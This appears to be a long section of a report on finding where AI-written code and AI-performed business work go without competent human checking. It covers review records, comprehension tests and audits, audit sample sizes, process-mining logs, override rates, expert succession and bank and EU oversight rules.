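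The answer also allows for a lot of unreviewed code. A company where people reviewed 68% of pull requests could truthfully say that they reviewed "most" of them. In a separate survey of 500 engineering leaders, reported in Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), 57% made the stronger claim that their teams use human review for every line of AI-generated code. Harness, which conducted the survey with LeadDev, sells software-release tools. The leaders may have been describing company policy, and the available records give little reason to think that so many teams fully follow such a policy.

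Few companies seem able to check their own survey answers. In the survey Kerner describes, 24% of respondents said their organizations track no code review metrics, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood a task may miss its mistake when it reviews the code, so such a review is weak evidence even that the code does what someone asked for.

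Developers are less positive about their own reviewing. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% said that at least half the time, they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said less often. In the interviews, one developer said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". Only 9% of the people the researchers contacted responded, and those who find reviewing a burden may have been more likely to answer.

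Most respondents thought using AI made their own code reviews faster and better, but those who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. The tools may still help, since overloaded reviewers may be the first to turn to them.

### Unrecorded reading and empty approvals

Review records can overstate or understate how much code people inspect. A developer may read every line an agent writes before opening the pull request, or go through it with a colleague on a call, and leave no record of either. The record may also be kept somewhere else. McIntosh and colleagues had to drop Android from their study because they could link only 2% of its changes to reviews, a figure that may reflect gaps in the data more than how Android's developers worked.

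An approval doesn't prove that anyone read the code. The reviewer may have trusted the author, seen that the tests passed, or accepted a review bot's assessment. An approval without comments should raise doubts about whether the reviewer read all of a 3,000-line change, but they may well have read all of a three-line change and found nothing to comment on.

A company can estimate the size of both errors by examining a sample more closely. In Checkout, Maya commented on 26 of the agent's 310 changes, reviewers silently approved another 129, and the remaining 155 had no independent human review. The company picks 40 of the silent approvals at random and finds from its tools' logs that the reviewer opened the changed files in only ten. It then picks 40 of the 155 and finds that in eight, the developer who directed the agent had gone through the code before submitting it.

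If those rates hold for the rest, people looked at about 32 of the silently approved changes and 31 of the others. Adding Maya's 26 gives 89 of the 310, or 29%, compared with 50% for human review coverage and only 8% for substantive review. Because the samples are small, the true figure could plausibly be from 20% to 37%. It could also be lower, since people may open a file without reading it. If the tools keep no such logs, the company can ask the people involved, preferably within a few days and without blaming anyone who admits to skimming.

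For each region, the map should show how many AI-written changes and lines went in without human review over the past few months. It should also show what share had any human review and what share had a substantive one. At the company, Email and Refunds should be among the first regions to investigate if nobody has commented on any of the agent's changes there. Search is less urgent because Ruth commented on 60% of the agent's changes there, but the company still can't tell from her comments alone whether she would catch a serious mistake.

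## Testing whether people can check the work

The company has to test Ruth to learn whether she would catch a serious mistake in the agent's changes to Search. Wheeler likewise argues for measuring understanding directly.

### Why records can't settle the question

Records describe what people did in the past, but the ability to check work can fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practicing the work themselves, and that they practice less as the system takes over more of it. An engineer who built a service by hand and has since only approved an agent's changes may understand it a little less each month, even though each approval makes her record look better.

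A team can also have good records even if nobody on it was ever able to check some of the work. In an invented case from Bodkin and colleagues, a five-person team builds a tool that trains many versions of an AI model, scores them, and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. Agents write about 70% of the code. The tests pass, and people review every pull request at a normal pace, but they leave fewer comments per line as the team's output triples.

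An auditor then asks the team to explain the tool. The team lead describes the design well and justifies the scoring method. But when the auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the lead says the tool leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first, and nobody in the meeting knows whether one already has.

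### Five tests, from cheap to costly

Suppose the agent recently changed Search so that out-of-stock products appear lower in the results. The company has at least five ways to test whether Ruth can check this work.

The quickest test is to have Ruth explain, without AI help, what the change does, why it works that way, and how it could go wrong. This takes perhaps half an hour and exposes someone who has never looked at the code. But Ruth could pass by memorizing the pull request's description, so the examiner should ask follow-up questions that the description doesn't answer. The examiner also has to know the code well enough to recognize a wrong answer. In a true blind spot, nobody on staff does, so a confident but mistaken explanation may pass.

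Asking her to predict the code's behavior avoids that problem, because anyone can mark the answers by running the code. The company gives Ruth ten searches she hasn't seen, such as one for a product that is sold out in one warehouse but not in another, and asks her what order the results will appear in. If the searches are too easy, she can do well just by knowing what the service is supposed to do. Also, a good score shows only that she knows what the code does, and a reviewer has to judge whether the code's behavior is right.

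The company can also ask Ruth where a change would have to go. If Search should start treating preorders as in stock, which files would she edit, and what else would she have to change to avoid breaking something? Her answers show whether she knows how the parts fit together, which the second group in Naur's compiler story didn't know. Her answer about what else would break matters more, because she might guess the right file from its name. Someone can check that answer by making the change on a copy of the service and seeing what breaks.

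Finding planted faults comes closest to real review. The company prepares ten changes on a copy of Search, plants a fault in five of them, and asks Ruth which are safe to merge. She could catch all five by rejecting everything, so the company also has to count how many sound changes she rejects. Faults that are too obvious would make the test meaningless. Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults. An agent can write more, but someone has to confirm that each one produces a wrong result.

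The company can test whether Ruth is able to find faults by telling her that there are some to find. If it instead slips one into her normal work without warning, the result also depends on her attention and workload. Someone who finds the faults only after a warning has what Ginac would call an attention problem, and the region isn't a blind spot. An unannounced test also needs a safeguard to stop the faulty change from reaching users if she approves it.

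Some of the planted faults should be in the region's most complicated code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed changes. The developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, but labeling a change as human-written or AI-written made no clear difference.

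The most laborious test is to break a copy of the service and have Ruth repair it, perhaps within an hour and without AI. Setting this up could take a day. The test can reveal gaps that finished work doesn't, as it did for the novices in Sankaranarayanan's experiment. Ruth might fix the outage by restoring the previous version, which is often the right response but doesn't show that she understood the fault, so the company should also ask her what went wrong.

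Someone may fail one of these tests and pass another, so the company should give most weight to the test closest to the check it needs. If Ruth fails, the company should test other people who might pass before marking Search as a blind spot.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) uses a similar test to study how AI affects what people learn from writing code. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the study, describes the engineers as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

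Participants had up to 35 minutes to do two small tasks with the Trio library. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered debugging, reading code, and the concepts behind Trio, all of which Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising AI-written code.

The AI group scored 17% lower (p = 0.010) and wasn't significantly faster. Some participants spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

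Scores within the AI group varied widely. After watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used AI | Time on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
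| Had it write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as they went | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug the code repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |

These scores are rough because only about 26 people used AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more skilled or more curious to begin with.

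The same paper describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people that found the opposite overall effect. Access to AI raised people's scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they later worked without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved people's performance while they had it but lowered their performance afterwards, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. So the fact that a developer used AI on a change is weak evidence of whether they understand it. How they used it may be more informative, and a company that has session logs could use them to decide whom to test.

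Bergh and Vassar tested what their students remembered about programming tasks they had done with or without ChatGPT. The students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, and those without it scored 69%. Both groups then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41%, and the other group scored 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten at about the same rate, so the gap arose while they were working.

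Right after the session, 85% of students without ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

Part of the gap may reflect time, since the ChatGPT group spent about 16 minutes on the tasks and the other group 24. People can also forget code and still understand it when they see it again, so these results are weaker evidence about checking than Shen and Tamkin's quiz. The results still suggest that forgetting may not be the main reason someone can't explain last week's change.

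### Whether other developers can take over AI-assisted code

Even if the person who submitted the code never understood it, someone else may be able to learn it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues tested this in *Echoes of AI* (2025) with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with AI assistants. In the second, 75 new people each received one of these versions at random and added another feature without AI.

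The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. But individual times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The researchers also found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code.

The experiment had only about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it can't rule out a moderate difference. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so the times leave out anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code. The data date from late 2024. Some people in the first phase relied heavily on AI, but the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent.

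Still, the result suggests that AI-assisted code isn't inherently much harder for a newcomer to learn, at least in a small application. For organizations with blind spots, a few days of work on an unfamiliar service may be enough to produce someone who can check it. Asking a developer to extend the code is also a good test of whether they can check it, and the company gets a useful feature.

### What reviewers want before they approve AI-written code

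Reviewers say they demand different evidence when AI wrote a change. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests, and asked each of them the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored work:

| Reviewer's answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
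| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves anyway and documents the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stops reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when AI wrote the change (65% versus 52%). But they were less likely to accept tests as enough, because an agent's tests can repeat its mistakes. They were also less likely to ask for clarification, perhaps because the person who prompted the agent may not know the answer.

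These answers describe people's standards, and the silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied suggest that people may not always meet them. If reviewers increasingly rely on their own reasoning, the quality of the review is limited by how well they can reason about the code. A reviewer who is wrong about the critical cases may approve a change more confidently than one who only saw that the tests passed.

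Rahman and colleagues use the term "understanding and ownership debt" for the risk of merging code that no human can explain or take responsibility for. When respondents chose what they would most like to have before reviewing an AI-authored change, 34% picked a statement from the submitter such as "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 16% for human-authored changes. They were no more likely to pick a named maintenance owner for AI-authored changes than for human-authored ones. A company that collects such statements could pick a few at random and ask the people who signed them to explain the changes.

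### How a comprehension audit works

Any test of understanding needs a pass mark. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people overseeing AI must retain a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. People below it may still approve the AI's work, but they no longer provide meaningful oversight. They propose regular checks without AI help to see whether people are still above the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't specify how to apply the threshold at companies developing the most advanced AI, or what should stop if people fall below it.

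Their own proposal is the comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. It would work as follows:

1. **Choosing a contribution.** The auditors pick a meaningful piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. It may include hundreds of commits. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of little human attention. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.
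2. **Preparing.** The auditors study the code, design, results and history without telling the team. They can use AI to learn about the work but have to understand it well enough to run the meeting themselves. They may decide that an audit isn't necessary and explain why in a report, unless they picked the contribution as part of a required sample.
3. **Giving short notice.** The team finds out only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which has to take place before the team could fill serious gaps in its knowledge. If it doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.
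4. **Holding the meeting.** For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze them or suggest answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.
5. **Grading.** The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and list any gaps they found.
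6. **Hearing appeals.** The team can correct a draft of the report and appeal the result to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't become a second chance to study. Any restrictions stay in place in the meantime.
7. **Pausing after a failure.** The company can't release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release its work and has to withdraw affected releases.

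The audits require three levels of understanding. Teams need a deep understanding of the design, the software's behavior, and the process they followed. They need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them. They need to know only as much about the inner workings of AI models as the field generally does, since nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does.

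Each important part of the work must have at least one person on the team who can answer questions about it, but no one has to know everything. For a map of blind spots, the person who can answer could also be outside the team.

A team fails if it has a serious gap in an important part, however well it answers the other questions. The team with the automated scoring tool would therefore fail. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important parts and some gaps caused by a colleague's departure. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining team about two months to relearn what that colleague knew.

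A team doesn't fail for poor judgment alone. In another invented case, an engineer sees one benchmark score swing by six points, reruns the test and reports only the new result. The engineer can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, and admits under questioning to having had no good reason to exclude the first run. The team passes, with advice to analyze errors more rigorously, because the engineer understands what happened and where the analysis was weak.

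Nobody has piloted comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria are immature. They propose a three-month pilot in which two full-time auditors conduct at least 22 audits, with no binding consequences. The auditors would grade separately at first and should agree at least 90% of the time.

If the pilot found few gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. To find out, the auditors could also question a few capable people who had never worked on the contribution. If these outsiders passed too, the audit would not be measuring what the team had learned from doing the work.

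### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the pilot would need about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company's staff. That comes to roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which a leading AI company could easily spare. The company with five services would need nearly six weeks of an expert's time to audit each one once. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the method may be hard to use widely, partly because few people have the expertise. A smaller company could have an engineer from another team prepare for half a day and ask questions for an hour, although this would be less thorough and less independent.

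The audits might also make people more careful even if auditors never pick their work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

Teams could cram for an audit. Short notice leaves them less time, and follow-up questions make rehearsed answers less useful. Auditors can also fail a team they suspect of using AI to answer. Cramming is a smaller problem for a map of blind spots, because the map should show whether anyone can check the work now, while an audit tests whether people understood it when they approved it. If Ruth can learn Search well enough in two days to find planted faults, the company has someone who can check it.

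Another worry is that companies will use the audits to blame individuals for systems that nobody could realistically have understood. Under the proposal, a failure counts as the team's, and the company may not use it in disciplinary action or performance reviews. That may be hard to guarantee, because a failed audit can delay a release and everyone in the meeting will know who couldn't answer.

Auditors may have reasons to be lenient. A company's own auditors may face pressure to let a release go ahead, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a review board to oversee the auditors and, as the strongest protection, mandatory audits by a firm the company doesn't choose. Neither exists yet. They concede that there are few qualified auditing organizations and few companies for them to audit, so it is doubtful that auditors could afford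 to report bad results.

A more basic objection is that people don't need to understand the work if other AI systems can review it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate by itself, which nobody has done. This reply is strongest for work where an undetected mistake could do serious harm. For a low-risk internal tool, a company might reasonably accept AI review even if nobody there can check the work.

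### How many audits an organization needs

An organization can't audit everything, but it can calculate how many random audits it needs to have a good chance of finding a problem. Suppose that a share f of all contributions would fail. A contribution chosen at random then passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

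1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To find the number of audits that gives a chance p of at least one failure, solve for n and round up:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

At a failure rate of 25%, eight audits give an 89.99% chance, so reaching 90% takes nine. The table shows the number of audits for other rates:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
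|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A small number of audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding but will often miss one that affects few contributions. If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, nine audits have only a 37% chance of finding any of them. Even a clean result leaves room for failures. At the 95% confidence level, nine passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, and 45 passes with a rate as high as about 6%.

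The formula assumes that the auditors never pass a team that should fail. If they catch only 60% of such teams, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 15 audits instead of nine for a 90% chance of finding a failure. The formula also assumes that they choose what to audit at random from the whole organization. Nine audits of the same team would reveal less, because people who understand one of their contributions probably understand others.

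### What one failed audit locates

A failed audit locates a gap in one contribution but doesn't show how common such gaps are or where others may be. If one of nine random audits fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 48%.

Suppose an organization has 40 regions, ten of which are blind spots. Nine random audits would almost certainly find at least one blind spot, but on average only about two, leaving about eight undiscovered. Random audits are therefore a good way to learn whether an organization has blind spots, but they are inefficient for finding all of them.

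The auditors should record which files or services the unanswered questions concerned, since one contribution may affect several regions of the map. They should then ask whether anyone outside the team can check those parts. If nobody can, the region is a blind spot, and the auditors should next look at other work by the same team and other regions where people used agents in the same way.

A pass is just as limited, because it covers only what the auditors asked about. The team with the scoring tool could have passed if nobody had asked what happened to a run that stopped early.

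The company can test people right away on Email, Refunds and Reports, where the records already suggest a problem because nobody has commented on the agent's recent changes. It can then use random audits for the services that look safe. It should report the two sets of results separately, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend. Even if all three services fail, the company will learn little about how many of the others would, because it chose those three for looking bad.

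## Mapping work outside software

The company with the five services also uses an AI agent for much of the work of paying its suppliers. Paid invoices have no version history, so the company needs other evidence to map this work. Here, a region of the map is a step in a workflow, such as matching an invoice to an order. The company can use event logs, approval records, staff lists and interviews to find out who did each step and who might be able to check it.

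Moving from software to other work is a smaller change than it sounds, because a version history is a kind of event log. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) treats it as one, and defines process mining as turning event data into insights about how work gets done, who does it and under which constraints. Process mining can also cover hiring, insurance claims or an AI company's experiments.

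### Rebuilding a workflow from its event log

An event log is a table with one row for each thing that happened. Each row gives a case (here, an invoice), an activity, a time and a user. The rows for one invoice might look like this:

| Invoice | Time | Activity | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7041 | 09:02:10 | Match to order | Agent |
| 7041 | 09:02:19 | Assign tax code | Agent |
| 7041 | 14:30:05 | Approve match | Priya |
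| 7041 | 14:30:09 | Approve tax code | Priya |
| 7041 | 16:00:00 | Pay invoice | Payment system |

Process-mining software sorts each invoice's rows by time and counts how often each activity directly follows another. Of 4,000 invoices in a month, for example, 3,700 may go straight from matching to tax coding, while the other 300 go to a clerk who queries the supplier first. The software draws an arrow for each pair of activities and labels it with the count. The diagram shows how the work runs in practice, including detours that the written procedure leaves out. Comparing the diagram with the procedure might reveal that the company paid 60 invoices before the warehouse had recorded a delivery.

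*From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that process mining, long used to explain what already happened, should also guide what agents do next. A search for blind spots mostly needs the older use.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses a public log of purchases at a multinational company, with 251,734 cases, 1,595,923 events (about six per case) and 42 kinds of action. The log distinguishes human users from system users, so the paper can report how many times people acted on the average case.

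A human touch, like an approval in code review, doesn't prove that anyone checked the work. The labels can also mislead, since "system" could mean either a fixed rule or an AI agent, and work that an agent does under a clerk's login looks like the clerk's own. As with code, the company should give each agent its own account.

### Marking each step

For each step, the company should record who or what produced the output, who approved it, how long approval took and how often the approver overturned it. Its map of last month's invoices might include these steps:

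| Step | Produced by | Approved by | Median approval time | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to order | Agent | Clerks | 50 seconds | 3% |
| Assign tax code | Agent | Clerks | 4 seconds | 0.1% |
| Query supplier | Clerks | Finance manager | 3 minutes | 2% |

The clerks handle supplier queries themselves, so that step can't be a blind spot in the sense used here.

The time between an agent's output and its approval can overstate how long the reviewer spent on it. Priya approved invoice 7041's tax code more than five hours after the agent assigned it, but the invoice spent most of that time in a queue. She approved the code four seconds after her previous approval, so she can't have spent longer than that on it unless she had looked at it earlier. If a log doesn't show when people open an item, the gap between one person's consecutive approvals gives a rough upper limit on review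 time.

Logs also miss some work entirely. *When Does AI Augment Work* (2026) recommends keeping a record of each workflow that includes the agent's tasks and authority, the points where people review or override it, its significant errors, and the total effort, including time spent checking and fixing its work. It also recommends gathering evidence from employees, because official data may miss unofficial AI use. If a clerk pastes supplier emails into a chatbot and sends the replies it writes, the log would show the clerk as their author. Interviews can reveal this kind of use, as well as whom clerks ask when they don't understand an invoice.

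### Why a near-zero override rate is ambiguous

The clerks overturned only four of the month's 4,000 tax codes. If they never overturn a correct code, then:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors the clerks catch

Very different situations can therefore produce the same figure:

| Agent's error rate | Share of errors caught | Codes overturned | Wrong codes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
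| 0.1% | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 4 | 36 |
| 5% | 2% | 4 | 196 |

The four-second approvals suggest that the clerks aren't checking, but a glance may be enough for a supplier whose tax code never changes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI on home-search sites, suggests tracking whether people open the AI's explanations. It argues that people who accept most recommendations and rarely look at the reasons are probably not verifying the recommendations. This signal can mislead too, because clerks who already know the right code wouldn't need the explanation.

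Checking a sample blind works better. The company picks 200 approved invoices at random and asks Helen, a tax accountant who did this work before the agent took over, to assign the codes without seeing the agent's answers. Someone then uses the tax rules to settle any disagreements. If ten of the agent's codes are wrong, its error rate on approved invoices is about 5%, though it could plausibly be from 2% to 9%. A 5% rate would mean that about 200 wrong codes got through last month and that the clerks caught only about 2% of the errors.

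If all 200 codes are right, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. That would be a good result for the agent, but the company would still know little about the clerks, who may have had almost no errors to catch. To learn whether they would notice an error, the company would have to plant some wrong codes, as it did with faults in Search.

If Helen's sample shows that the clerks miss most errors, they may not know the tax rules, or they may know them but trust the agent too much. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) shows how to distinguish these two causes. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit, and the study compared people who checked such cases with and without an AI assistant. It measured over-reliance by counting cases where people with the assistant followed its wrong recommendation but people without it got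 the answer right.

People relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Without help, they did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement they had to check, but people and the assistant together did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. So a person can be worse than an AI system at a task and still be useful for checking its work. The company could run the same comparison by hiding the agent's suggestion from half of the clerks. If those clerks still get the codes wrong, they lack the knowledge, and the step is a blind spot unless someone like Helen is available.

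A high override rate doesn't prove good checking either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms that used a test to screen job applicants. Managers who seemed to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another in which only some judges did better than the tool. A company should therefore compare the outcomes of accepted and overturned items where it can observe both.

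### How doctors edit AI-drafted notes

Outside software, medicine has some of the best data on people approving AI output. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which an AI tool listened to clinic visits and drafted 7,545 notes for physicians to edit. The vendor reported how much of the AI's wording physicians kept, but only for 960 of the notes (12.7%).

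In those 960 notes, the median physician edit changed 9.0% of the words, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains some of the variation. The median was 8.3% in family practice but 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat). Personal style and care probably also matter. The data can't show whether a physician who changed 2% of the words had an excellent draft or barely read it.

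These physicians were at least in a good position to check, because they had been in the room. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, since the reader has to notice that something is missing. A colleague who wasn't at the visit would often have no way to tell that the note left out a symptom. Only one or two people may therefore be able to check this step, and only while they remember the visit.

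Physicians treat other AI drafts differently. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. A hospital shouldn't assume that people check one kind of AI output the same way they check another, even if the same people approve both.

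To study such edits, an organization has to keep the AI's draft as well as the final version. Together they give departments outside software something close to the diff that software teams already have. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* compares the two versions to identify what clinicians changed, which overall similarity scores don't show. Correcting a dose is much better evidence that someone checked the draft than rewording a greeting, though both may change only one word.

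### Scoring the loss of an expert

Helen retires next spring, and nobody else at the company has ever assigned tax codes by hand. The nuclear industry has a method for this kind of problem, because its plants run for decades and many of its experts are close to retirement. In 2017, the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, published guidance that scores each employee from 1 to 5 in two ways:

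| Score | When the person will probably leave | How hard the knowledge is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; takes 3–5 years to learn; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but partly documented or available at other sites; takes 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or shared with colleagues; takes 1–2 years |
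| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by current procedures and training; takes less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; new hires need little training |

Managers multiply the two scores. A product of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, including a plan to pass on what the person knows. The plan may include interviews by someone trained to draw out undocumented knowledge, or a successor who works alongside the expert. The IAEA also recommends a plan for anyone whose knowledge scores 5, even if they aren't due to leave for years, because they could resign or be promoted sooner.

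Managers tend to rate their best performers as irreplaceable, so the IAEA advises the whole management team to review the scores. When an agent has taken over someone's work, managers seem more likely to underrate that person's knowledge. Helen's manager might reason that the agent assigns the codes and the procedures are up to date, and give her knowledge a 2. Multiplied by 5 for her departure date, that gives a total of only 10. But the company needs her to judge whether the agent's codes are right. That takes years of experience with the company's products and their tax treatment, and only some of what she knows is written down, so a 4 is more realistic, which raises the total to 20.

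The method needs two other changes. One is to score steps as well as people. Once Helen leaves, a list of employees no longer includes her, so it doesn't show that tax coding has lost its last expert. A matrix in the IAEA's guidance avoids this by listing how many people a unit needs in each area of competence and how many it has. In its example, a unit needs three people who know instrumentation and control but has none. The company could add a column for each step the agent performs and count only people who have passed a test of checking that step.

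The other change is to allow for skills that fade before anyone leaves. If Helen were staying another six years but never coded another invoice, a score of 1 for her departure would be too low. The company could estimate when she will no longer be able to check the agent reliably, and use that date if it comes before her departure. Estimates of how long a successor needs may also be out of date, since new accountants used to learn by doing the work that the agent now does.

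The company can address several of these problems by having Helen and a successor code a blind sample by hand every month until she retires. This keeps her in practice, trains the successor and measures the agent's error rate.

Nuclear operators use the method. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African electricity company, includes the same two factors and a separate section on knowledge held by outside suppliers. Supplier knowledge matters for AI too, because the vendor that set up an agent may be the only one who knows its rules. But the scores depend on managers' judgment, and the IAEA suggests measuring success by whether people carry out more than 80% of the plans. An organization could meet that target even if the successor can't do the job.

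### Model inventories and independent validation at banks

Banks have long kept lists of the statistical models they rely on, such as formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators in April 2026, says an effective inventory holds enough information to understand each model's risks. Validating a model involves examining its design and assumptions, comparing its output with what later happened, and monitoring it in use. Validation normally takes place before the bank first uses the model.

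The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. To map blind spots, the bank should assess these three qualities separately. A model that involves AI is a blind spot if nobody at the bank has the expertise to criticize it. An expert who reports to the model's developer may be able to find a fault but be reluctant to say so, and the bank can fix that without training anyone.

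Several steps in a workflow may depend on one model, so a model inventory can't serve as a workflow map. A bank that wants both an inventory and a map should list, for each model, every decision that uses its output and who could challenge that use.

The April 2026 guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". For example, it covers a statistical credit score but not an agent that summarizes an applicant's documents for a loan officer. Banks should still use their existing risk management to choose controls for these tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, explains that the guidance replaces the 2011 version, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and isn't enforceable. The regulators planned to ask the industry about its use of AI.

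Examiners have since received separate material on these tools. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new term for AI, announced a framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic AI.

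In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying an AI system less by its technical sophistication than by the possible consequences of its failure, how much authority the bank gives it, and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The same reasoning could help a bank decide which steps to test first. However, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks.

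### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many hiring tools and some AI in medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

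These duties don't apply yet. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Originally, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It also weakened a duty that already applied to AI providers and users generally. They must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

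The company's invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool that ranks its job applicants would. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much the overseers have to understand. A recruiter may know that the tool handles career breaks badly and have full authority to overrule it, but still need someone who knows welding to tell whether it ranked a particular welder correctly.

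## Combining the measures into a map and testing it

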